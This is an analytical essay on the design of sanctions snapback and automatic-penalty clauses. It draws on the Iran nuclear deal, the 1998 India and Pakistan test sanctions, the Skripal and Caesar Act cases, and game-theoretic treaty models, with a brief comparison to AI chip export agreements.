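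If the president did not certify, or reported a material breach that Iran had not cured, a 60-day window opened for a bill to restore the sanctions. The U.S. Congress had written the bill in advance, including its title, with one blank for the names of the laws to restore. Only the party leaders in each house, or their designees in the Senate, could introduce it. Debate was limited to two hours in the House and ten in the Senate, so opponents could not filibuster the bill and a simple majority could pass it.

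The bill would still have needed the president's signature, so a president who wanted to keep the deal could veto it. A president who wanted to end the deal could restore most of the sanctions without it. The procedure mattered mainly because it forced leaders to consider a vote and would have barred further relief under the agreement, including by later presidents.

### October 2017

Donald Trump certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017 and then, on 13 October, declined to do so. He relied on the fourth point, saying that the suspension of sanctions was not proportionate to what Iran had given up. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits.

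No leader in either house introduced the bill during the 60-day window, which closed in mid-December with the sanctions still suspended. Trump's administration had not asked for the bill. Trump instead wanted Congress to amend the Review Act so that sanctions would return automatically if Iran crossed certain thresholds, even after the deal's limits had expired. Two Republican senators, Bob Corker and Tom Cotton, worked on such a plan, but Congress never passed it.

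Congress designed the certification as a check on a president who was too lenient with Iran. The first president to withhold it thought the deal itself was too lenient, and he left the decision to Congress, which did not want to make it. In *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing* (2025), Jonas and Davidson, two American lawyers, set out a "better than nothing" case for the Act, based on its giving Congress a say and requiring transparency. In their subtitle, however, they call its defects dangerous and increasing.

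One defect of the Act is that its procedures start only when the president sends Congress an agreement. The Act has no expiry date, so it still applied when Trump announced a deal with Iran in June 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that a promise to negotiate nuclear limits later might not count as an agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran", which the Act does not define. If a president decides that a deal falls outside the Act and does not submit it, he need not wait for a review or report breaches, and Congress cannot use the fast procedure for restoring sanctions.

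### Relief by waiver

Trump did not need the bill, because President Obama had delivered most of the American relief through temporary waivers that lapsed unless the president renewed them. According to the Congressional Research Service, waivers of the sanctions on foreign banks that handle Iranian oil payments last 120 days and can be renewed if the president sends Congress a report and a certification. Other Iran laws allowed waivers of 180 days.

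When a sanctions waiver expires, the sanctions apply again even if the other side has complied, and nobody has to allege a breach or win a vote. Iran had accepted an arrangement in US law similar to the six-month suspensions that, according to Zarif, Kerry had proposed for the UN resolutions.

On 8 May 2018, four days before the waiver for the bank sanctions was due for renewal, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA and would restore all the sanctions it had lifted. Congress did not vote on the decision, which did not rely on the Review Act's definition of a material breach.

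In principle, only the sanctions that Congress had written into law could return without government action. The State Department issued new, shorter waivers so that companies had 90 or 180 days to wind up their business in Iran, though many began leaving well before the deadlines. In August Trump signed an executive order restoring measures that Obama had imposed and then revoked by order, and in November the Treasury put hundreds of people and companies back on its sanctions lists.

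### The Glenn Amendment

The waivers left the president nearly all the discretion, but an older law, the Glenn Amendment of 1977, gave him almost none. If the president determines that a state outside the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT has exploded a nuclear device, he must impose a fixed list of sanctions "forthwith". According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), he could delay them for at most 30 days while Congress was sitting and could not waive them on his own, and only a new law could end them.

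India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on it two days later. He did not use the 30-day delay in either case, and so appeared to give up a fast route to a waiver that, under the law, came with the delay.

The sanctions ended most American aid, all arms sales and all government export credit. They banned American banks from lending to either government except for food purchases, restricted exports of goods with military uses, and required the United States to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. The United States could not block those loans alone, but the G8 group of large economies agreed to hold back all but humanitarian lending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, the World Bank postponed about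 $1 billion in loans to India within weeks, and Japan suspended nearly $1 billion of its own. International support for economic penalties was therefore greater than Roberts's account of 1998 suggests, though most of it concerned loans and aid rather than trade.

The sanctions did modest economic damage. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a trade model to estimate the cost at $320 million for India, $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. India's government estimated the country's loss at about $1.5 billion, but the economy still grew by 5.6 percent in 1998. American companies told the Commission that foreign customers were coming to see them as unreliable suppliers.

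Officials had a lot to interpret even though the sanctions were automatic. The administration took until 18 June to announce how it would apply them. The law exempted humanitarian aid without defining it, so officials decided that family planning and polio prevention qualified. In July they said the United States would abstain when the International Monetary Fund voted on a rescue loan for Pakistan, which they regarded as meeting a legal requirement to "oppose" such loans.

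Congress began dismantling the sanctions two months after the first of them took effect.

| Date | What Congress or the president did |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempted farm export credits until September 1999, and medicine permanently |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for a year, which he began doing within weeks |
| 25 October 1999 | Congress let him waive all the sanctions indefinitely, along with older nuclear sanctions on Pakistan |
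| 22 September 2001 | President Bush removed the last restrictions, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington |

Congress first eased the sanctions to help American farmers. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of a type of wheat grown in the Pacific Northwest, and it was about to hold an auction that American growers could not enter without export credits. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt the credits from the sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the House debate hardly mentioned nuclear weapons. The report also attributes the easing of sanctions partly to the growing influence of Indian-Americans and American companies' interest in the Indian market. By late 1999 Pakistan was better off under American nuclear sanctions law than at any time since 1990, although it had tested six nuclear bombs in the meantime and its army had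 just overthrown its elected government.

The law also failed to stop India or Pakistan from testing. Pakistan tested two weeks after seeing the United States punish India. It had less to lose because earlier American sanctions had ended most aid in 1990. The law may have deterred other governments that depended more on American help, but there is little evidence of why a government did not test.

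The president's inability to lift the sanctions did as much harm as their failure to deter the tests. After the tests, the Clinton administration wanted India and Pakistan to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, but it could not offer sanctions relief in return until Congress acted. An early draft of the 1999 law would have suspended the sanctions for five years. The State Department preferred a waiver that the president could use when he chose, because he could bargain with it.

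### Salisbury and the two-stage penalty

The US Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 sets out two rounds of sanctions. A president who finds that a government has used chemical weapons must first cut off aid, arms sales and certain export licences. The government can avoid the second round if, within three months, it stops using the weapons, gives reliable assurances that it will not use them again, and accepts inspections. Otherwise, the president must impose at least three of six further measures, which the law firm O'Melveny lists as opposition to international loans, a ban on American bank loans, a general ban on exports, a general ban on imports, a downgrade of diplomatic relations and a ban on air travel.

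In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A 1991 US law gives the president 60 days to determine whether a government has used chemical weapons once he has persuasive information that it has. The State Department, which holds this power for him, did not reach its finding until 6 August. Three months later it found that Russia had not met the law's conditions and said it was "consulting with Congress". The law requires this consultation but sets no deadline for it, so the government could prolong it, as *US Opens Door to New Russia Sanctions After Skripal Attack* (The Moscow Times, 2018) noted.

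The second round took effect in August 2019, nine months after that finding and seventeen months after the attack. It was much lighter than the list allowed. Akin Gump's *Second Round of U.S. Sanctions on Russia* (2019) describes tighter licensing of chemical and biological goods and a ban on American banks making non-rouble loans to the Russian state or buying its new non-rouble bonds. The ban did not cover state-owned companies. The United States also opposed international loans to Russia. The administration did not impose the general import ban, the downgrade of relations or the ban on flights.

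The same thing happened after Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The second round was due by early June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), but the Biden administration imposed it in late August. A state under the first round therefore knew roughly what could come next and could reasonably expect it to be late and mild. Still, the graded design avoids the all-or-nothing choice that snapback gave the E3, and it leaves a government with a further penalty to threaten after the first.

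A president can also waive most of these sanctions by certifying that the waiver is essential to national security and giving Congress 15 days' notice, according to the law firm Covington (2018).

### Congress reviews the relief

In 2017 many members of Congress feared that Trump would lift the sanctions on Russia, so Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act. The votes were 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate, enough to override a veto. The Act turned several of Obama's executive orders on Russia into law. It also requires the president to notify Congress before lifting certain Russian sanctions, and to wait 30 days, or 60 over the summer, while Congress considers a resolution to stop him. He can lift them afterwards if no resolution becomes law.

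The main test came in December 2018, when the Treasury gave notice that it would lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal and two related firms after the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska agreed to reduce his stakes. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting them. In the Senate, 57 members supported blocking the move, three short of the 60 needed to end debate, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019. The delay did force the Treasury to explain the terms in public.

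In April 2024 the House debated the *Iran Sanctions Relief Review Act of 2023* (Congressional Record, 2024), which would have let Congress review waivers of Iran sanctions in a similar way. It did not become law.

Congress did the opposite with Syria. The Caesar Act of 2019 threatened sanctions on foreigners who did significant business with Assad's government or helped rebuild the country under it. After Assad fell, Trump waived the Act for 180 days at a time. Syria's new government and its supporters in Washington argued that investors would not build power stations under a six-month waiver, and in December 2025 Congress repealed the Act in the defence bill for fiscal 2026.

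The repeal's conditions are weak. The president must report to Congress within 90 days, and then every 180 days for four years, on whether Syria is fighting Islamic State, keeping foreign fighters out of senior posts, protecting minorities, refraining from unprovoked attacks on its neighbours and carrying out its agreement with the Kurdish-led forces in the north-east. If two reports in a row are unfavourable, he may consider sanctions on individuals, but he does not have to impose any, and the Caesar Act does not return.

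The first difficult case arose within weeks, in January 2026, when Syrian government forces took much of the north-east from the Kurdish-led forces. The United States helped broker a ceasefire and a new agreement on merging the two armies. A law that restored the sanctions automatically would have damaged Syria's economy during those talks. Because the sanctions did not return, investors had a reason to believe the relief would last, but Syria's government also learned that one of the conditions was negotiable.

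### Commitments that run one way

The best argument for these laws is that they make it hard for a president to ignore a breach. Clinton had been building closer relations with India, but he still sanctioned it within two days of the first of its 1998 nuclear tests. The UN Security Council has never acted that quickly on North Korea. The laws also make the threat of sanctions more believable than a speech would, because the target knows that a friendly president cannot simply promise to overlook a breach.

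Laws that restore sanctions work best when the trigger is a visible event, such as a nuclear explosion. If the law depends on a president's judgement, he can avoid imposing sanctions by not making the required finding. From 1985, American aid to Pakistan depended on a yearly certification that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents gave it every year through 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm the Afghan resistance against the Soviet army, and withheld it in 1990, after that army had left. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pakistan probably became able to build a bomb sometime in the 1980s, so at least some of those certifications seem too lenient.

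The ease of restoring sanctions makes a US promise of relief less credible. The Review Act and the 2017 Act slow a president who wants to lift sanctions but not one who wants to restore them. When talks to revive the JCPOA began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave the deal again, and the Biden administration could not give one. Even a resolution of approval under the Review Act would not have guaranteed this, because it would have permitted the sanctions waivers without requiring a later president to renew them.

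Congress could narrow the gap by passing a law that lifts the sanctions outright and restores them only if a named body finds a defined breach. The promise would never be complete, because a president could still impose new sanctions under emergency powers and a later Congress could repeal the law. But a president would at least have to act openly against the law's purpose, whereas in 2018 the president only had to decline to sign a renewal. The same would be true of an AI agreement in which the United States relaxed its export controls on chips, since the executive branch can tighten most of those controls by regulation.

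## Why lifting sanctions and restoring them are not mirror images

The American president could end Iran's sanctions relief in 2018 by declining to renew a waiver, but Iran had waited much longer for it. According to the United Nations summary, Samantha Power told the Security Council that Iran had to cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 percent before the UN sanctions ended. The IAEA confirmed the required steps on 16 January 2016, 180 days after the Council adopted Resolution 2231, whereas restoring the sanctions takes 30 days from a letter to the Council.

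The sanctioning governments had a reasonable case for this difference, since they didn't want to give up their pressure in exchange for promises. Drafters can set a legal timetable as they like, but they have much less control over what companies, other governments and the target do.

### Oil returned faster than investment

The best figures on relief come from the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018), published weeks before the American withdrawal. Iran's financial year begins in March, so 2016/17 is roughly the first year of relief. The report's figures for 2017/18 are estimates.

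| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, million barrels a day | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Oil and gas export revenue, billion dollars | 26.9 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Growth of the whole economy, percent | −1.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Growth outside oil, percent | −3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Oil recovered quickly because the wells already existed and a buyer could commit to one cargo at a time. Over the two years Iran earned about $60 billion more from oil and gas than it would have at the 2015/16 level, though higher prices account for part of that. The rest of the economy responded more slowly, growing by only 0.9 percent in the first half of 2016/17, which the IMF (2017) attributed partly to continued difficulty in getting finance. Iran also struggled to bring its earnings home, and its reserves fell by $8.7 billion between March 2017 and early 2018 despite a healthy trade surplus.

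The large contracts had barely begun when the relief ended. Iran ordered 200 Western aircraft, according to The New Arab's *Iran receives five new planes before sanctions bite*. By August 2018 it had received 16, three from Airbus and 13 from the smaller manufacturer ATR. Boeing had delivered none of its 80 and, according to Arabian Aerospace, had never entered the Iranian order in its books. Planemakers take years to fill orders this large for any customer, so caution explains only some of the shortfall.

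### Overcompliance

Many firms and banks fear penalties and so refuse business that sanctions law permits. This practice, called overcompliance, was common in Iran's case. In May 2016 John Kerry met senior European bankers in London and told them that they had nothing to fear if they made their normal checks. After the meeting, Standard Chartered announced that it would not take new Iranian clients or carry out new transactions involving Iran. Deutsche Bank told CNNMoney (2016) that it still generally restricted business connected to the country. Days later, Global Trade Review found that none of the nine large banks it named had reopened its Iranian business.

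The banks were weighing modest profits in Iran against a small chance of a very large loss. BNP Paribas, HSBC and Standard Chartered had already paid billions of dollars to settle accusations of breaking sanctions. American law still barred Iranian transactions from passing through the US financial system in dollars, so a bank could make a costly mistake while doing otherwise legal business.

Some of the lenders' reluctance was ordinary prudence. In a passage reproduced in The Iran Primer's *IMF Report on Iran's Economy*, the IMF listed the reasons as remaining sanctions, money-laundering concerns, hidden ownership of Iranian companies and the poor health of local banks. The last three would worry any careful lender, even in a country that had never been under sanctions.

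The possibility of snapback added to these worries. According to Euronews' *Kerry tries to reassure nervous European banks on trade with Iran* (2016), one problem was that banks feared legal business could become illegal retroactively if sanctions returned. The risk of sanctions returning can also deter long-term investors more than short-term traders. Suppose a factory in the target country costs 100 to build and earns 20 a year for ten years, but earns nothing once sanctions return. Leaving interest aside, an investor who is sure that the relief will last expects a profit of 100. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that sanctions return before that year's income arrives, the expected profit falls to about 17. At 15 percent, the investor expects to lose 9 and stays away. Either risk would matter little to somebody buying a single oil cargo over two months.

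A snapback clause that investors take seriously can reduce what the target gains from complying, and so weaken its reason to comply. The loss falls mostly on long-term investment, which the Iranian government wanted at least as much as oil sales. But the clause was probably not the main deterrent to investors in Iran. In a survey of British-based companies looking at Iran, 25 percent of senior executives named the remaining American sanctions as their top concern, more than named any other. The United States could also restore its own sanctions without using the UN clause, as it did in 2018. And without the clause, Iran would probably not have received sanctions relief.

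### The exit of May 2018

On the day of Trump's announcement, the Treasury secretary said that Boeing and Airbus would lose their export licences, which ended about $40 billion in aircraft deals, according to Fortune's *Trump’s Iran Deal Exit Halts Historic, $40 Billion Boeing, Airbus Deals* (2018). Airbus is a European company, but it needed American licences because more than 10 percent of the parts in its aircraft came from the United States.

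Eight days after the United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018, the French oil company Total said it would leave its Iranian gas project unless Washington exempted it from sanctions. Total had signed a 20-year contract in July 2017 to develop part of South Pars, the world's largest gas field. Total's *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018) explains that the company could not stay because American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States, compared with less than €40 million spent on the Iranian project. In August, Iranian state media reported that China's state oil company CNPC had taken over Total's share, according to DW's *China's CNPC takes over Total's share in Iran gas project*.

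Oil buyers took longer to leave, partly because Washington let some of them keep buying until May 2019. NDTV's *China Didn't Just Quietly Buy Iran's Oil. It Funded Its Wartime Economy* cites figures from the tracking firm Kpler showing that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day in May 2018 to roughly 200,000 in August 2019. In those fifteen months, exports fell by more than twice as much as they had risen over two years of relief.

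### INSTEX

The E3 set up the company INSTEX in January 2019 so that European and Iranian firms could trade without cross-border payments. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter owed money by Iran, and a partner company in Tehran would match payments on the Iranian side.

INSTEX completed one transaction, the sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medicine in March 2020. Its ten shareholder governments closed it in 2023, saying Iran had blocked every proposal after that sale for political reasons (UK government, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX*, 2023). An Iranian spokesman replied that Europe was covering up its own failure to become financially independent of the United States (Financial Tribune).

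Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose writer had helped to propose INSTEX, attributes its failure mostly to the Europeans. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, Iran's exports to Europe were too small to offset its imports. INSTEX needed euros to cover the gap, but European governments never arranged a supply. Finance ministries and central banks also resisted a project meant to blunt American sanctions. This seems a better explanation than Iran's refusals, because even full Iranian cooperation could not have balanced the payments. Iran's refusals do explain why INSTEX failed to process even the small medical sales that European exporters wanted.

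### What paragraphs 14 and 15 protect

Resolution 2231 describes the deal as promoting "normal economic and trade contacts" with Iran, but few companies would sign contracts if they expected to be punished for them when sanctions returned. Paragraphs 14 and 15 were presumably meant to reassure them.

Under paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231, restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the restoration. But the activities under those contracts must be consistent with the JCPOA, the resolution itself and "the previous resolutions", whose sanctions return. Read literally, the exemption protects only contracts that the restored sanctions would not prohibit anyway.

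Paragraph 15 gives more useful protection, because the Council "decides" not to impose retroactive measures on companies for business they did before the sanctions returned. It attaches the same condition about the previous resolutions, though the Council can hardly have meant to punish trade it had just allowed. In the rest of the paragraph, the Council only says that it intends no harm and "encourages" governments to reduce any that occurs. So a company could be fairly confident that its past deliveries were protected, but not that future ones would be.

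Paragraph 28 lets a person or company on the sanctions list pay what it owes under an earlier contract, on certain conditions. Paragraph 29 asks governments to ensure that Iran cannot bring claims over contracts that the sanctions prevented. Barring those claims makes it cheaper for a foreign company to leave Iran, and Iran bears the loss.

None of these paragraphs limits American sanctions, which worried companies most. The US Treasury had promised not to punish earlier legitimate business, but the law firm Steptoe pointed out that this promise would not protect existing contracts. The Treasury later offered companies 180 days, "as a general matter", to wind up their affairs. Under guidance from December 2016, reproduced by Iran Watch (2016), any further deliveries could bring sanctions, even under contracts signed earlier. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of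 Sanctions* (2018), OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, gave companies dealing in aircraft, cars, gold and metals only 90 days. They could still collect payment for goods they had fully delivered in time. Some planemakers said they could not use even the 90 days, because Washington had revoked the licences they needed.

### The coalition and the programme

Russia and China voted for the last of the six UN sanctions resolutions on Iran in 2010, but rejected its return in 2025. The sanctions the United States reimposed in 2018 depended less on other governments' support, because companies such as Total and Airbus complied against their own governments' wishes. Companies that needed neither dollars nor American parts did not comply.

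China bought about 650,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2017, when the trade was legal. In 2025 it bought roughly 1.4 million a day, more than 80 percent of Iran's oil sales, according to Hindustan Times' *How China Helped Iran Cushion the Blow of Sanctions*. China's large state oil companies had left the trade to protect their relations with Washington, and small private refiners replaced them, paying through minor banks with little business abroad. Iranian front companies in Hong Kong helped handle the money. By the time the UN sanctions returned, Iran had years of practice in getting around sanctions, and it kept that experience when particular measures changed.

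The nuclear programme did not return to its earlier state either. Iran had never enriched uranium to 60 percent when the Council imposed the old sanctions, and by 2025 it had a large stockpile at that level. Restored sanctions can forbid Iran to enrich more, but they can't remove what it has made or erase what its engineers have learned from running better centrifuges. (Chips already delivered under an AI agreement would pose a similar problem.) Iran also kept the money it had earned during the relief. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security that it was unrealistic to expect Iran to return fully to the deal within the 30 days, mainly because nobody could easily verify what remained at the bombed sites.

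### Quick on paper, weak in trade

As Davenport had expected, trade hardly changed when the UN sanctions returned in September 2025. In February 2026, Iran exported an average of 2.17 million barrels of oil a day, 20 percent more than in January. The figure comes from United Against Nuclear Iran, an American group that campaigns for pressure on Tehran, and appears in Arab News' *Iran oil stuck at sea surges*.

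High exports show that the return of UN sanctions had not frightened Iran's remaining oil customers into giving up purchases the sanctions allowed. Those customers were mostly small refiners who had already ignored harsher American sanctions. The exports do not show that anyone was breaking the six UN resolutions, which never banned buying Iranian oil.

The later fall in Iran's oil exports had other causes. Chinese imports of Iranian crude averaged about 530,000 barrels a day in July and August 2026, 48 percent below the pre-war level, according to The National's *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (2026). The United States reimposed its naval blockade on 13 July (Liu and Chen, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, 2026).

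Iran had a few weeks of sanctions relief after an interim deal with Washington in June 2026. It shipped more oil, but sales were slow, partly because Iraqi, Emirati and Qatari oil was selling at bigger discounts. American sanctions returned in July.

### Remedies

A clause could let existing contracts continue after sanctions return. This would help investors most, but a 20-year gas contract like Total's would then shelter the target from much of the penalty until 2037. Protecting contracts only until investors recover their costs would keep most of the benefit. The hypothetical factory takes five years to earn back its cost. If sanctions could not interrupt it during that time, its expected profit at a 10 percent yearly risk would rise from 17 to about 44, and it could not make a loss. The clause should also cover only contracts signed before the notification. Paragraph 14 covers contracts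 signed at any time before sanctions return, so without its restrictive condition Iran could have spent the 30 days after notification signing new ones. The US Treasury avoided this in 2018 by protecting payments only under contracts signed before the day of the announcement.

Graded restoration would bring back arms and nuclear measures first, and restrictions on banking or civil aircraft only if the breach continued. Banks and airline suppliers would then have some warning, and a small breach would put less civilian trade at risk. But paragraph 13 records Iran's warning that it would stop performing its commitments if the old sanctions returned "in whole or in part", so even the lightest step might have ended the deal. A future agreement would have to specify that a partial penalty releases the target from only a matching part of its obligations.

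The parties could also put money in escrow, an account that a third party controls, and release an instalment after each verified step. The target would be paid for complying even if every commercial bank stayed away. After a breach, the remaining money would go back to the payers. INSTEX might have worked better with such a fund. But no parliament is likely to set aside anything close to the $60 billion that oil sales brought Iran, and a government hostile to the deal could still pressure the bank that held the account.

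Compensation would cover cases where the side restoring sanctions is at fault. Iran was complying when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and it received nothing for its losses. Paragraph 29 would have made it harder for Iran to recover money even after a wrongful snapback. A better clause would allow claims if an independent body found that a state had restored sanctions without a breach by the other side. Claims would be paid from a deposit made in advance, since a government that had just left the agreement would be unlikely to pay.

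The same deposit could cover companies' losses, and covering Total's would have cost less than €40 million. Compensation would not have kept Total in Iran, though, because it feared losing its American banks. To stay, it asked for a waiver that included protection from secondary sanctions, the penalties Washington imposes on foreign firms for dealing with a target. An agreement meant to bring such firms back would need that protection in writing from the United States, lasting at least until they recover their investment.

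## Do automatic penalties make enforcement credible or brittle?

Total gave up its Iranian gas project for fear of American penalties. Iran's leaders had less reason to fear UN penalties. They began exceeding the deal's nuclear limits in 2019, and Britain, France and Germany did not use snapback until 2025. Automatic penalties are meant to make the UN's threats as believable as Washington's. Governments have also tried them in trade, public finance and climate policy, with mixed results.

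### Binding the enforcer

The usual argument for automatic penalties comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he says he won't pay more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does, the seller has to believe him, because any higher price would cost the buyer more in total than the house is worth to him.

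Automatic penalties can make a threat more credible when the threatener would rather not carry it out. Sanctions reduce the enforcer's trade, strain its alliances, and may end its inspectors' access. Before a breach, the enforcer may be willing to risk this because the threat might prevent the breach. After a breach, the threat has failed, and Schelling points out that "both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment". A government considering cheating can foresee this and expect to negotiate its way out of sanctions. It has less reason to expect that if sanctions return unless somebody stops them.

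Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out. In one of his examples, from 1950, the American officials who ran the Marshall Plan said they would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. The threat was not plausible because they had never fixed the starting amounts, so nobody could have seen afterwards whether a country's share had gone up or down. He accepted that a precise threat may need an arbitrary line, such as punishing people for carrying weapons because that is easier to see than the intention to use them. A trigger such as "significant non-performance" leaves too much to judgement to meet his standard.

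A change in the rules for oil tankers suggests how much a visible trigger can improve compliance. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) takes the case from research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and for more than twenty years ships discharged many times the legal amount. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The penalty became heavier as well as easier to apply, so the visible trigger can't explain all of the improvement.

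Commitment can also come from a leader's own public. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a threat believable. A leader can sink costs, for example by spending money to mobilise troops, or tie his hands by ensuring that he would suffer later if he backed down, usually because voters would punish him. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they run a greater risk of war.

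The snapback clause did little to commit the E3 to act, because they had never told their publics which Iranian breach would trigger it and so lost little by leaving it unused. Their letter of 8 August 2025 set Iran a deadline, and Washington, Tehran and the E3's own parliaments would all have noticed a retreat. The letter probably committed the E3 more firmly than the ten-year-old clause had.

### Why governments keep a way out

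Most treaties are much looser than Schelling's advice would suggest. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) examined a random sample of treaties registered with the UN and found that the typical one has an end date and the average one lets members withdraw. She remarks that the end dates are hard to reconcile with the common view that governments gain credibility by tying their hands. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) counted formal punishments in a sample of 234 treaties.

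| Subject | Treaties in the sample | Share with a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46 percent |
| Human rights | 41 | 44 percent |
| Security | 47 | 17 percent |
| Environment | 43 | 9 percent |
| All | 234 | 33 percent |

Even the figure for security comes from a generous count. Koremenos treats a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment clause, so the Biological Weapons Convention is included.

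The NPT has no punishment clause, although its members have strong reasons to cheat. Koremenos argues that its drafters left punishment out deliberately, to keep flexibility or to hold very different members together, and that everyone understood violators could still be punished. This is plausible but hard to prove from the treaty's text, which would look the same if the drafters had failed to agree on a penalty.

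Many trade agreements contain escape clauses, which openly let a government suspend part of what it promised without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain these clauses as a response to domestic political uncertainty. A leader who signs a tariff agreement doesn't know how hard domestic industries will press for protection in five years. If every departure brought full retaliation, a leader under extreme pressure might abandon the agreement. With an escape clause, he can raise one tariff for a while, compensate his trading partners by lowering another, then return to the agreed terms with his reputation intact.

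The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough that governments don't use it all the time, but low enough that they use it under severe pressure instead of abandoning the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. They cite another of Fearon's models, in which governments that expect to be bound for a long time bargain harder over the original terms.

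Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning about escape clauses suits tariffs better than weapons. An importer can repay a trading partner for a year of higher tariffs, but a government that used a year's suspension of its NPT obligations to build a bomb would still have the bomb afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner note that the American and Soviet strategic arms agreements contained no escape clauses.

Downs and his co-authors often take the other side of this argument. They think that countries comply well with treaties despite little enforcement mainly because the treaties ask for little, as a school orchestra plays few wrong notes if it chooses easy pieces. In their tariff model, two countries that would otherwise charge each other 100 percent can sustain a 5 percent cut with a threat of two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37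 percent.

But Downs and colleagues also explain why governments avoid severe penalties. Every leader expects to face pressure to cheat at some point, so leaders choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to. One response is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules. Governments would then have to choose between a strict agreement with few members and a loose one with many. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether governments actually face this choice.

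### A model with invented numbers

A small model puts both arguments together. It needs six quantities, all for one year:

- *q* is the chance that the others detect a real breach.
- *f* is the chance of a false finding against a party that has complied.
- *r* is the chance that the penalty follows a finding.
- *L* is the party's loss if it does.
- *G* is its gain from a breach.
- *B* is its benefit from membership.

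A party that breaches gains G and expects to lose q × r × L. A party that complies still expects to lose f × r × L, because it may be penalized by mistake. A party therefore complies if (q − f) × r × L is greater than G. An honest party stays in the agreement if B is greater than f × r × L.

Suppose that q is 0.6, G is 20 and B is 5.

| Case | f | r | L | (q − f) × r × L, which must exceed 20 | f × r × L, which must stay below 5 | Result |
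|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer usually holds back | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60 | 9 | 1.8 | Cheating pays |
| The penalty is nearly automatic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 60 | 27 | 5.4 | Cheating doesn't pay, but an honest party leaves |
| The same, with more accurate findings | 0.02 | 0.9 | 60 | 31.3 | 1.1 | Parties comply and stay |
| The same as the second case, with a lighter penalty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50 | 22.5 | 4.5 | Parties comply and stay, by a small margin |

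Raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 deters breaches, but it also triples the loss an honest party expects from mistakes. In the second row, that loss leads honest parties to leave the agreement.

The two remedies for the second row are not equally good. If false findings happen in one year out of ten, the expected penalty, r × L, has to be between 40 and 50. Drafters would have to judge it very precisely, and a government's losses from sanctions are hard to estimate. If false findings happen in one year out of fifty, any expected penalty between about 35 and 250 works.

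A penalty can both deter cheats and keep honest parties in only if f, the chance of a false finding, is less than q × B ÷ (G + B), which here is 0.12. Above that, drafters can't make up for unreliable findings by making the penalty larger or more certain, because neither r nor L appears in the formula. They could instead raise B, the value of membership. If B were 10 rather than 5, the limit on f would rise to 0.2.

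The model leaves out legal withdrawal, among other things. A party that wants the gain of 20 could leave the agreement and take it, since membership is worth only 5. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT three years before its first nuclear test. A penalty clause therefore has to keep applying to a party that withdraws in order to do what the agreement forbids, or leaving has to hurt the party in some other way.

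The size of a penalty also affects the chance that anyone will impose it. Schelling wrote in a footnote that a threat is "too large" only if its size makes people doubt it, such as a threat of atomic destruction for small misdemeanours. If doubling the penalty L from 60 to 120 makes the enforcer so nervous that the probability r of imposing it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected penalty drops from 18 to 12. Schelling proposed dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, since carrying out the first few makes the rest believable.

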